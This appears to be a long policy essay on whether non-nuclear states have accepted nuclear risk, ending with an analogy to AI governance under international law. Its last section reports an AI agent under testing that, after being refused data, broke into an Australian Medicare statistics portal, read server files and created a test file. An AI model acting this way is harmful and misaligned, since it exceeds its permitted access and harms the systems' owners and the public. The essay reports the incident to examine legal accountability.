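At a webinar in March 2025, Oliver Meier of the European Leadership Network praised the report as a useful collection of evidence and arguments but criticised its tone. He thought calling deterrence "a dangerous, misguided, unsustainable and unacceptable approach to security" would not help a discussion with governments that see nuclear weapons as a source of stability. He and Kmentt agreed that the NPT's review process was the best place for that discussion, but VCDNP reports that both doubted its present format would allow a frank one.

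New START, which had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a successor, two months before the NPT's members met in New York. Its expiry removed a legal obstacle to either country building more weapons. UA.News reported that Khalilur Rahman, the president of the General Assembly, later said strategic arsenals had no binding limits for the first time since 1972.

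Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian. Some of the nine were increasing their stockpiles. At the NPT conference, the European Union criticised China's "opaque nuclear build-up".

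European specialists were also discussing new nuclear arrangements. *Mind the Deterrence Gap*, published in February 2026 by the European study group ENSG, assessed five policies, four of which relied on nuclear weapons. One of the four was for individual countries to acquire their own. This fits the ban treaty members' warning that when governments call nuclear weapons essential to their security, other governments may want them too. But the study group also pointed to growing doubts about American protection, so a supporter of deterrence could argue that unreliable protection encourages proliferation and stronger protection would prevent it.

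The NPT conference lasted four weeks and ended on 22 May without an agreed document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also ended without one, so the last agreed outcome dates from 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts but did not submit the last one for adoption.

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft with the fourth. The later text still mentioned Article VI, the ban treaty and the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of nuclear war. It no longer contained:

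- the statement that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle states to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely;
- criticism of states that modernise or enlarge their arsenals;
- references to no first use and a successor to New START;
- concern about nuclear sharing and the protection of umbrella states.

The final obstacle to agreement, however, was a paragraph about Iran. The American delegate said that his government had been ready to accept the fourth draft and accused Iran of holding the other members "hostage". Iran's delegate replied that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked his country, and accused them of using the conference to distort the facts. The conference's collapse is therefore weak evidence that the nuclear-weapon states refused to discuss disarmament. The fourth draft is better evidence of how little they were prepared to concede, because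 even if the conference had adopted it, the non-nuclear states would not have gained the commitments they most wanted.

The NPT remains in force, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded its members that their obligations had not changed. She told the nuclear-weapon states that it was wrong to expect others to keep their promises not to acquire nuclear weapons while failing to meet their own duty to disarm. The next review conference is due in 2031.

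### The first Review Conference of the ban treaty

Six months later, on 30 November 2026, the ban treaty's members opened their first Review Conference at the same headquarters, with the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo presiding. More than 100 members, signatories and observer states sent representatives, according to Báo Mới's *Khai mạc Hội nghị Kiểm điểm lần thứ nhất*. Do Hung Viet, who had presided over the failed NPT conference, spoke for Vietnam.

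South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, says in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) that international instability makes eliminating nuclear weapons more urgent and does not justify delay. The 2025 report had similarly argued that disarmament may never happen if it must wait until states no longer feel threatened, because some states will always feel weaker than their rivals.

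Lamola also recalled that South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. Its experience shows that a government can give up a working arsenal and remain secure. But South Africa dismantled its few bombs around 1990, when the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, so its example also supports governments that say security must improve before disarmament. It is a less useful guide for a country like Pakistan, whose main rival still has nuclear weapons.

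Delegates discussed how to bring more states into the treaty, help victims of nuclear use and testing, and clean up contaminated land. They also wanted progress on a system for verifying disarmament, which the negotiators had left largely undefined in 2017. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that governments and campaigners raised concerns about the growing role of deterrence and the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems.

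The members planned to finish on 4 December with a final document that would serve as a five-year action plan. News reports published up to 3 December mention no adopted text, so it is not yet known whether they agreed on one.

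## Is nuclear risk accepted or contested?

The ban treaty's members say they live with nuclear risk against their will. Yet nearly all also belong to the NPT, which left five states with nuclear weapons, and most took part in the decision to extend it indefinitely. A defender of deterrence can cite that record as consent to the risk, so what these governments agreed to matters.

### Four responses to an imposed risk

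Suppose a factory releases chemicals into a river above a town. The town accepts the risk if it signs an agreement allowing the discharge. It acquiesces if it knows about the discharge and stays silent when anyone would have expected a protest. It contests the risk if it publicly disputes the factory's right to pollute, for example in court. It refuses the risk if it tells the factory that it does not consent, and it can also refuse to cooperate by forbidding town employees to work at the factory.

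A town may have to keep drinking risky water whether it accepts the risk or contests it, so putting up with a risk is weak evidence of accepting it.

By these definitions, the General Assembly's 1994 request was not a refusal, because it asked the Court a question whose answer could have favoured the nuclear-armed states. The opinion was not a refusal by governments either, since it came from fourteen judges who represented none of them. Governments did contest the risk in their pleadings when they told the Court that using nuclear weapons was illegal, but they argued mostly about what the law forbids and less about whether they had consented to it. Australia's 1973 complaint that fallout had reached its territory without its consent was a clearer refusal.

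The ban treaty is harder to classify because its articles are promises about the members' own conduct. A state that promises never to host nuclear weapons refuses to cooperate with deterrence, but that promise does not deny other states permission to endanger it. The preamble goes further and contests the legality of using nuclear weapons. The plainest refusal to accept nuclear risk is in the 2025 report on the members' security concerns, which denies that the international community ever accepted a right to impose such risks.

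Africanews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of an "unacceptable level of the risks" when the Review Conference opened. She was judging the danger, but only governments or their peoples can refuse to accept it.

### NPT membership as consent

The case for acceptance starts with the NPT's near-universal membership. In May 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, giving up the power to threaten to end it if disarmament stalled. Judge Schwebel counted this as acquiescence in deterrence.

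Even if he was right, the argument covers only the five arsenals that the NPT recognises, so membership of the treaty cannot show that anyone accepted the risk from the other four nuclear-armed states. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices in May 1998, the Security Council unanimously condemned the tests.

The NPT bargain included a duty on the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to negotiate disarmament. Non-nuclear governments often call their own promises conditional on that duty. This is true of the bargain's purpose but less clearly of its legal form, because no NPT provision makes those promises lapse if the five fail to disarm. Under the general law of treaties, a state specially affected by a serious breach may suspend the treaty towards the state responsible, but it would first have to show the breach, and the Marshall Islands could not find a court able to rule on one.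 Still, the other members agreed at most that the five could have nuclear weapons while negotiating to eliminate them, so a government that means to keep its arsenal indefinitely cannot rely on that agreement.

Consent also means little without a better alternative. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume rejected the idea that a poor peasant consents to his government by staying in the country. He wrote that this was like saying a man carried aboard a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Similarly, a state that leaves the NPT remains within reach of fallout and weakens the treaty that discourages its neighbours from building bombs.

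The same reasoning applies to the treaty's 1995 extension. A government that feared nuclear war above everything had good reason to support it, because letting the treaty lapse might have produced more nuclear-armed states. The members adopted the extension without a vote, together with disarmament aims that included finishing a test-ban treaty by 1996. The General Assembly had sent its question to the Court five months earlier, so nobody could mistake their silence for agreement. The extension does show that most non-nuclear governments cared more about preventing proliferation than about keeping a means of pressure on the five nuclear powers, but it does not show that they accepted deterrence itself, as Schwebel's argument requires.

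### Silence about the nuclear powers' conditions

The Court's opinion contains better evidence of acquiescence. The judges noted that Latin American governments had not objected to the conditions that nuclear-weapon states attached to their promises about the region's nuclear-free zone.

The Latin American governments knew about the conditions that nuclear states had attached to their promises not to use nuclear weapons against them. The conditions directly concerned their safety, and they had years in which to object. These are the usual requirements for treating silence as acceptance. By staying silent, the governments accepted that nuclear use under those conditions would not break the promises. They did not thereby agree that such use would be lawful, which depends on the rest of international law.

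Similarly, a zone member that accepted Britain's promise with its exceptions could not accuse Britain of breaking the promise in an excepted case. The member could still argue that a nuclear attack would violate humanitarian law, as Mexico did before the Court in 1995. A Latin American government also had a practical reason for its silence, since it might have lost the promise by objecting, and even a limited promise was better than none.

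### States that ask for protection

Umbrella states, which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, have accepted nuclear risk more openly than other non-nuclear states. Their governments have judged that this protection is worth the danger.

Governments that accept nuclear protection can judge the risk worth taking only for their own countries. A household that agrees to store explosives for a fee has not agreed on behalf of its neighbors. Estonia's acceptance of American protection is good evidence that Estonia prefers this risk to the risk of invasion, but it doesn't show what Kiribati prefers.

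### Counting states and people

According to UA.News, the ban treaty had 75 parties and 26 other signatories when its Review Conference opened. Four of the parties (the Holy See, Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue) are not UN members. The table compares both groups with the rest of the UN. Its population shares are approximate, based on UN estimates for 2025.

| Group | States | Share of UN members | Share of world population |
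|---|---|---|---|
| Parties to the ban treaty | 75, of which 71 are UN members | 37% | 22% |
| Signed but not ratified | 26 | 13% | 9% |
| Nuclear-armed states | 9 | 5% | 46% |
| Umbrella states (NATO's other 29 members, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Belarus) | 33 | 17% | 9% |
| All others | 54 | 28% | 14% |

Just over half of the UN's members have signed or joined the treaty, but they have less than a third of the world's people. The nine nuclear-armed states have nearly half, mainly because India and China are so large. The table counts each country's whole population on the side its government has taken, whether or not anyone asked the people, so it doesn't show that half of humanity accepts the risk.

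The people most relevant to the question of imposed risk live in states with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally's protection. They make up about 45 per cent of the world's population, and roughly two-thirds of them live in countries that have signed or joined the ban treaty.

General Assembly votes show wider opposition than treaty membership does. These are the results from the 2025 session, as listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*:

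| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Share of all members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons | 135 | 11 | 33 | 70% |
| Follow-up to the Court's 1996 opinion | 127 | 35 | 16 | 66% |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 | 62% |
| Convention on the Prohibition of the Use of Nuclear Weapons | 116 | 50 | 11 | 60% |

Support varies little between resolutions, but opposition ranges from 11 votes against a resolution about humanitarian harm to 50 against one about a convention to prohibit the use of nuclear weapons. Many allied governments are evidently willing not to oppose the first but will vote against anything that might restrict deterrence.

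Voting for a resolution on the ban treaty commits a government to less than joining the treaty does. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that the resolution called on all states to sign and ratify the treaty. 119 states voted in favour, but only 97 UN members had signed or joined the treaty by the end of November 2026, so at least 22 of the governments that voted for the resolution had done neither. Support is not growing. In the Assembly's First Committee, the vote on the treaty was 123 to 42 with 16 abstentions in 2021 (United Nations, 2021) and 121 to 44 with 12 abstentions in 2025. The treaty gained one party, Tonga, in the year before the Review Conference.

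Japan's annual resolution on a common path to a world without nuclear weapons shows how much the choice of text can matter. The Assembly adopted the latest version on 3 December 2026 by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions, according to *我が国核兵器廃絶のための決議案の国連総会本会議での採択* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). In committee, the United States and France had abstained while China and Russia had voted against it, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reported.

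Japan did not attend the ban treaty's Review Conference that week, even as an observer. South Africa, which presided over the conference, was one of the six states that opposed the Japanese text in the Assembly, according to *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Since Japan supports nuclear deterrence and South Africa opposes it, the vote is not a reliable measure of opposition to nuclear weapons.

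More than a hundred governments have repeatedly made their opposition clear in the yearly votes. Acquiescence requires silence, so these governments have not acquiesced to deterrence. Their votes have not created a prohibition, but nobody can reasonably infer from their conduct that they regard deterrence as lawful.

### What opinion surveys measure

Surveys offer a partial check on whether governments speak for their people. In Japan, an umbrella state, Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog asked a nationally representative sample of 1,333 people whether their country should join the ban treaty. About 75 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent against, they reported in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020). As an experiment, they had some respondents read arguments against joining before answering,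 and a majority of that group still supported it.

In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, an Infratest dimap poll for the television programme *Panorama* asked Germans what should happen to the American nuclear weapons in their country. About 40 per cent wanted them to stay as they were, 12 per cent wanted them modernised or increased, and 39 per cent wanted them removed. Polls before the invasion had found much less support for keeping them.

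*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, reports a YouGov survey of what Americans would approve in a war. The survey described a war that began with an Iranian attack on an American aircraft carrier. Respondents chose between a ground invasion expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city expected to kill 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent preferred the nuclear strike. When expected civilian deaths rose to two million, the figure was still about 48 per cent.

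These results are less contradictory than they look because each question involved a different trade-off. Japanese respondents were asked about a treaty, and most were told little about the possible drawbacks of joining it. Germans were asked just after a nuclear-armed state had invaded a nearby country. Americans were given a scenario in which their country could save 20,000 of its soldiers by sacrificing foreign civilians. The American result also gives people in other countries reason to worry, since voters in a nuclear-armed democracy may not restrain their government on behalf of foreigners.

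None of the three surveys included a question about what annual chance of nuclear war a person would accept in return for protection. Someone who wants their country to join the ban treaty may also want American protection, and Japanese voters have repeatedly elected governments that rely on it.

### Australia and the Marshall Islands

Australia argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons were illegal, but its lawyers also asked the judges not to answer the question. A year earlier, a defence white paper had said that the country would continue to rely on American nuclear forces to deter a nuclear attack. Gareth Evans allowed a reasonable time for disarmament, which made the legal argument somewhat easier to reconcile with that policy.

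Three decades later, Australia still relies on American protection and has not signed the ban treaty. In 2018 the Labor Party promised to sign and ratify it in government, after taking account of several conditions. After Labor returned to office in 2022, Australia stopped voting against the Assembly's annual resolution on the treaty and began to abstain.

Australia has therefore argued against nuclear weapons while accepting their protection. A government can think a practice wrong and still benefit from it until it ends without contradicting itself. But the longer the arrangement lasts, the less convincing its objections become, and a government that believes nuclear threats are illegal has difficulty explaining why it wants an ally to make them.

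The Marshall Islands presents the reverse difficulty. It sued all nine nuclear-armed states and voted in 2017 to adopt the ban treaty, but it has neither signed nor joined the treaty. A count of opponents based on treaty membership would leave it out.

The Marshall Islands depends on the United States for its defence under the Compact of Free Association and hosts an American missile-testing range at Kwajalein Atoll. Palau has a similar compact and ratified the ban treaty in 2018, so the compact alone does not prevent membership, but Palau has no comparable missile range. The Marshall Islands has another reason to hesitate, because the treaty would require it to care for victims of nuclear testing on its territory. A state can stay outside the treaty for reasons like these and still strongly oppose the nuclear risk.

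### Whose disaster counts?

Many governments contest nuclear risk, but this does not show that the nuclear-armed states wrong anyone by creating it, because people object to many things that others are entitled to do.

Philosophers who wrote about deterrence during the Cold War were concerned mostly with civilians in the enemy's cities. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared threatening these civilians to tying babies to car bumpers so that everyone drives carefully, which might prevent accidents but would use the babies as a means. People in Kiribati have a different complaint, because nobody threatens them in order to deter anyone. Deterrence would work equally well if its effects could not reach them. They are more like people who live beside a chemical plant, who are exposed to danger as a side effect of what the plant does.

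The American philosopher Gregory Kavka thought that a complete prohibition on endangering innocent people would be too strict, because it could leave a country defenceless against a nuclear-armed enemy. In the 1980s he proposed that it is wrong to threaten large numbers of innocent people and put them at risk of death *disproportionately*. Whether the risk to outsiders is disproportionate depends on whose safety counts. If the safety of Americans and Germans counts, the islanders may be bearing a risk for somebody else's benefit. If only the islanders' own safety counts, a defender has to show that deterrence protects them on balance, which nobody has done.

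Kavka also suggested that when nobody can estimate the risks precisely, a government should choose the policy less likely to end in any disaster. He regarded both nuclear war and Soviet domination as disasters for the United States. He preferred deterrence because he thought it was less likely to lead to nuclear war than unilateral disarmament was to lead to Soviet domination.

Robert Goodin reached the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Disarmament as a Moral Certainty* (1985). He argued that because the probabilities are so unreliable, a government should not stake so much on them and should instead choose a policy that rules out the worst outcome. But one state's disarmament does not rule out nuclear war between others, and a state can rebuild weapons it has destroyed.

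Kavka's rule fits the position of a superpower, but its result depends on who applies it. Soviet control of Western Europe would have been a catastrophe for the people living there. For a Pacific islander, it would probably have been a smaller disaster than the fallout or famine from a nuclear war, so an islander could accept Kavka's reasoning in full and still reject deterrence.

Henry Shue asked what kind of deterrence, if any, could be justified. He favoured a small force aimed at military targets over one that threatened cities. Less smoke and fallout would then reach other countries, provided the war stayed limited. An outsider's objection may therefore give a government reason to change how it deters, even if not to stop deterring.

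### Is the objection a veto?

If every state exposed to nuclear risk could veto it, deterrence would have to end at once. Robert Nozick explained in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why nobody can have a veto over every risk. Driving a car endangers strangers who have not agreed to it, and a society that forbade all such acts could hardly function. Anyone who defends a veto must therefore restrict it to very serious risks.

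Even that version is hard to apply when objections conflict. Kiribati might veto nuclear deterrence, while Estonia might veto its removal. A defender can answer that American weapons would themselves harm the islanders, whereas Russia would be the one invading Estonia. This distinction is fair, but it is weaker where the United States has promised protection and Estonia has relied on that promise. Every exposed country would also have a veto, including an aggressor's friends, so Belarus could demand that NATO disarm.

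The other extreme, treating the objection as only one consideration among others, takes the islanders too lightly. A government would add up the expected harms and benefits to everyone and give their refusal no weight of its own. American officials could have argued in the 1950s that nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands harmed a few thousand people and protected hundreds of millions. Even if that were correct, the islanders would have had a serious complaint, since they received most of the fallout and had no say.

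Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), falls between these two positions. It holds that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare one person's objection with another's, so a small benefit to each of millions of people cannot outweigh a grave loss to one. But they disagree about how to treat a harm that may never happen.

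Johann Frick argued in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that a person's objection to a risk becomes weaker as the harm becomes less likely. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill one in four people in countries that took no part in it. If the annual chance of war is 0.35 per cent, the figure Nate Silver assumes, each of those people has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying from one every year, nearly six times the average person's risk of dying in a road accident. If the annual chance of war is only 0.01 per cent, the risk is 1 in 40,000, far below the risk from road accidents. The two risks are equal when the annual chance of war is about 0.06 per cent. We cannot tell from the historical record whether the true chance is above or below that figure, so we cannot tell from it how strong the objection is on this view.

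On another view, the strength of a person's objection depends on the harm they would suffer if the risk materialized. A person who starves after a nuclear war then has a very strong objection to deterrence. But someone who dies in a conventional world war that deterrence would have prevented has an equally strong objection to abolition. If the theory only allows comparisons between one person's objection and another's, it provides no obvious way to choose between them.

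The comparison with road accidents leaves out fairness. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A pedestrian endangered by traffic can usually drive or take a bus, buys food that arrived by lorry, and may vote for a lower speed limit. Kiribati cannot impose a comparable danger on anyone, because it has promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, and it has no vote in the governments that could fire them. The system is plainly not reciprocal, and whether it works to Kiribati's advantage is disputed.

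The objection is therefore best understood as a claim that a state creating nuclear risk owes the people exposed to it reasons they could accept, and stronger reasons the graver and more one-sided the risk is. On this view, non-nuclear states do not have a veto, but a nuclear-armed state cannot meet its duty by pointing out that its own citizens are safer.

Such a claim covers smaller requests as well as disarmament. In 2025 the General Assembly demanded that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, people keep control over the systems that command them, including any that use artificial intelligence. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. Some of them may have had good technical reasons for voting no, but a state that rejects even a request for a safeguard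 ought to explain its decision to the people it endangers.

Requests for assurances have met less open resistance. Pakistan proposes an annual resolution calling for international arrangements to protect non-nuclear states from nuclear use or threats. In 2025 no members voted against it, although 60 abstained. The committee approved it again in 2026 by 122 votes to none, according to Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition*. These assurances would reduce the chance of a deliberate attack on a non-nuclear state, but would not protect it from the smoke or fallout of a war between other states.

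Compensation is realistic only for lesser harms, such as slight contamination from a distant explosion. After a large nuclear war there might be no government able to pay, and money could not bring back the dead. Even for nuclear tests, compensation has fallen far short. Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, the United States provided a fund of 150 million dollars for the damage its tests caused in the Marshall Islands. A claims tribunal later awarded more than two billion dollars, most of which the fund could not pay.

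### Can governments consent for their people?

By its terms, the same agreement fully settled all past, present and future claims from the tests. The Marshallese government thus gave up its citizens' further claims when it was just emerging from American administration and nobody knew how great the damage would be. In 2000 it asked the US Congress for more money because circumstances had changed, but did not get it.

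In April 1954, weeks after the Bravo test, a group of Marshallese petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or, failing that, make them safer. The United States, the trustee responsible for the islands, was conducting the tests and continued them until 1958. The government that could legally consent for the islanders was also the one endangering them, so its consent could not justify the risk.

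Governments ordinarily accept deadly risks for their citizens, as when they approve nuclear power stations or send conscripts to war. This is tolerable because a government should be acting for the people it exposes, and because they can replace it and change the policy if it judges badly. The Dutch government therefore has a fair claim to have accepted nuclear risk for Dutch voters, while North Korea's government has no such claim for its citizens. Many NPT members were also dictatorships when they joined, which weakens the treaty as evidence of what their populations wanted.

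Voters in a democracy can close a reactor if they discover that their government misjudged it, but they could not undo a large nuclear war, and perhaps few of them would be left to vote. A government could still accept the risk, but it needs much clearer authority to do so than it gets from an election fought mainly over taxes and health care.

Nobody can give consent for people who do not yet exist. A government might instead act as their trustee, like a guardian managing a child's inheritance. The guardian may risk some of the money on investments for the child's sake, but she may not bet all of it to protect her own house. Deterrence could meet this standard if it gave later generations a better chance of inheriting a peaceful world, but not if it protected only the people alive now. Whether it does improve their chances is again the disputed point.

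Kavka pointed out in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) that large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children. This complicates the claims of future people, since someone born in 2100 might never have existed if governments had disarmed a century earlier. She could hardly say that disarmament would have made her life better. If leaders in her time started a nuclear war, she would have an ordinary complaint against them, because she would already be alive. It is harder to say what complaint she would have against the governments of 2026 for leaving those leaders the weapons, unless people have a duty not to pass on such a danger to whoever inherits it.

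## What an equivalent objection to AI development would look like

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. People in other countries had no say in whether anyone should build them, but could suffer if a system escaped its developers' control or helped someone make a weapon. Their governments are in a similar position to states without nuclear weapons, and could likewise ask the World Court for an advisory opinion or conclude a treaty without the states where the main developers are based.

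### Two questions for the Court

The General Assembly could ask either of these questions:

1. Does international law in any circumstance permit a state to develop, or let a company develop, AI systems that people might be unable to control?
2. What must states do under international law to prevent AI systems developed within their jurisdiction from seriously harming other states and present and future generations, and what are the consequences if they fail?

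The first question's weakness is that it follows the wording of 1994. In answering that question, the judges looked for a specific prohibition and found none. A similar search would find even less about AI, which no treaty bans and many governments are competing to attract. The Court would probably reply that no rule authorises or forbids such systems, and the developers' governments would cite the lack of a prohibition. A government could also argue that it needs the most advanced AI to survive against a rival, which might lead to another exception like the one in reply E.

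To answer the first question fully, the judges would also have to estimate how likely people are to lose control of an AI system. In 1996 the court declined to estimate the risk of nuclear escalation, and experts disagree even more about the risk of losing control of AI.

The second question concerns duties, as does reply F, which all fourteen judges supported even though they split over the use of nuclear weapons. Vanuatu and other island states also asked about duties when they sought the Court's 2025 opinion on climate change. The UN General Assembly took up that opinion in a resolution, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026), which passed by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions.

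The second question assumes that development may continue if states are careful enough, which would disappoint anyone who thinks that no amount of care is enough. Governments could also claim to have met a general duty already, as the nuclear-weapon states do with Article VI. The drafters could make that claim harder by asking about particular duties, such as whether a state must stop a company from training a system that nobody can show to be controllable, or whether it must make companies warn other countries when their systems break into computers there. The judges could answer both questions without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

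The request for an advisory opinion should come from the General Assembly. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has adopted a recommendation on AI ethics, but the Court might refuse its request, as it refused the World Health Organization's.

### What states owe others for their companies' conduct

The no-harm rule requires due diligence, which means a state must take reasonable care to prevent serious harm abroad but need not guarantee that none will happen. The rule covers private activities because the state breaches it by failing to supervise them. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the World Court held that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

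A later ruling applies the idea to risks that scientists do not yet understand. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2011 advisory opinion by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea about companies that mine the deep seabed. The tribunal said that states sponsoring these companies must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage, even where the evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A government that ignored such indications would not be showing due diligence.

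No international court has yet applied this duty to AI. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by the non-profit Partnership on AI, concludes that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting on computers and websites. On this view, the duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse, and protects companies and individuals abroad as well as states. But an agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state. States also usually answer only for harm they could have foreseen, and an agent may do things that nobody predicted.

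National laws on compensation do not fill this gap well. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that cross-border harm is built into the way companies supply AI, while liability rules mostly apply only within one country. Suppose an American model runs on a server in Ireland and causes a Kenyan hospital to lose its records. The hospital would have to work out which country's courts could hear its claim, and whether the model's developer or the company that ran it was at fault.

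### Does the right to life require states to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, make the fullest case for an existing legal duty to regulate AI. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, international law does not let states use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay precautions.
2. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create.
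3. That obligation therefore extends to threats that are grave but uncertain.
4. Advanced AI may threaten human extinction, although experts disagree about how likely this is.
5. States must therefore regulate its development.

The first premise is well established for the environment, since treaties on climate, fish stocks and hazardous chemicals all contain some version of the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's reach beyond the environment is disputed. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thought it applied only to the environment.

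It is also unclear how much a precautionary approach would require. On the strictest reading, a developer must prove that its system is safe before releasing it. Judge Weeramantry supported shifting the burden of proof in this way in 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against France. He reasoned that the state creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. AI companies likewise know far more about their unreleased models than any foreign government does. But Weeramantry was dissenting, and in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the Court said that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

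The second premise has firmer support. The European Court of Human Rights has found that governments must protect people from dangerous activities, such as running a rubbish tip or a reservoir near their homes. Governments must have rules for licensing, operating, securing and supervising such an activity, even when it is run by a company that human rights law does not bind directly.

These cases apply less securely to AI, because the officials involved usually knew of a specific danger. At the Turkish rubbish tip, for example, experts had warned of a methane explosion two years before one killed 39 people. Druzin and colleagues also cite a complaint that Torres Strait Islanders brought against Australia over rising seas. The UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers that might arise 10 to 15 years later, so it can examine a threat that is not imminent. But in 2022 most of its members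 found no violation of the islanders' right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from AI, although it is hard to know how much time remains.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to regulate. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work, so a government with a modest reporting scheme could claim to comply.

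Critics of precaution think it would do more harm than good. John McGinnis argued in 2022 that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are large and certain while there is no consensus that it threatens humanity. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warned in 2019 that precautionary rules would slow growth and social progress. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) favours separate rules for particular uses of language models over general rules. These critics all wrote before Druzin and colleagues, and they object to the policy rather than the legal argument.

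Much of this criticism draws on the American lawyer Cass Sunstein, who objected that precaution can rule out every option, because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks. But Sunstein accepted a narrower precautionary rule for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Druzin and colleagues use this concession well against McGinnis, because waiting to know more is a poor plan if the evidence might arrive with the disaster. Vanuatu's ambassador made the same point about climate change in 1991: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

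The reply does not show which precautions to take. Stopping AI research might delay medicines that would save many lives, and if only careful countries stopped, a careless one might take the lead. Supporters of nuclear disarmament face a similar problem. Precaution is easier to defend when it imposes little burden and leaves open the choice to continue or stop, as with independent tests or a duty to report failures.

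People outside the developers' countries would also struggle to enforce the right to life. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for harm abroad from activities on its territory. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when it refused to hear Portuguese applicants' climate claims against 32 other countries. The United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights or accepted individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee. A resident of Kiribati therefore has no human rights tribunal that could hear a challenge to American policy on AI.

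### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Sydney time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company was still testing the model, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

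OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI agents had entered at least five Australian government websites.

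Australia's most direct claim is against OpenAI under Australian law. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". But hacking offences normally require intent to gain access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break in. A government review therefore suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes. A company would commit the offence if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This standard is close to the due diligence that international law requires of states, but a new offence would not normally cover a breach that had already happened.

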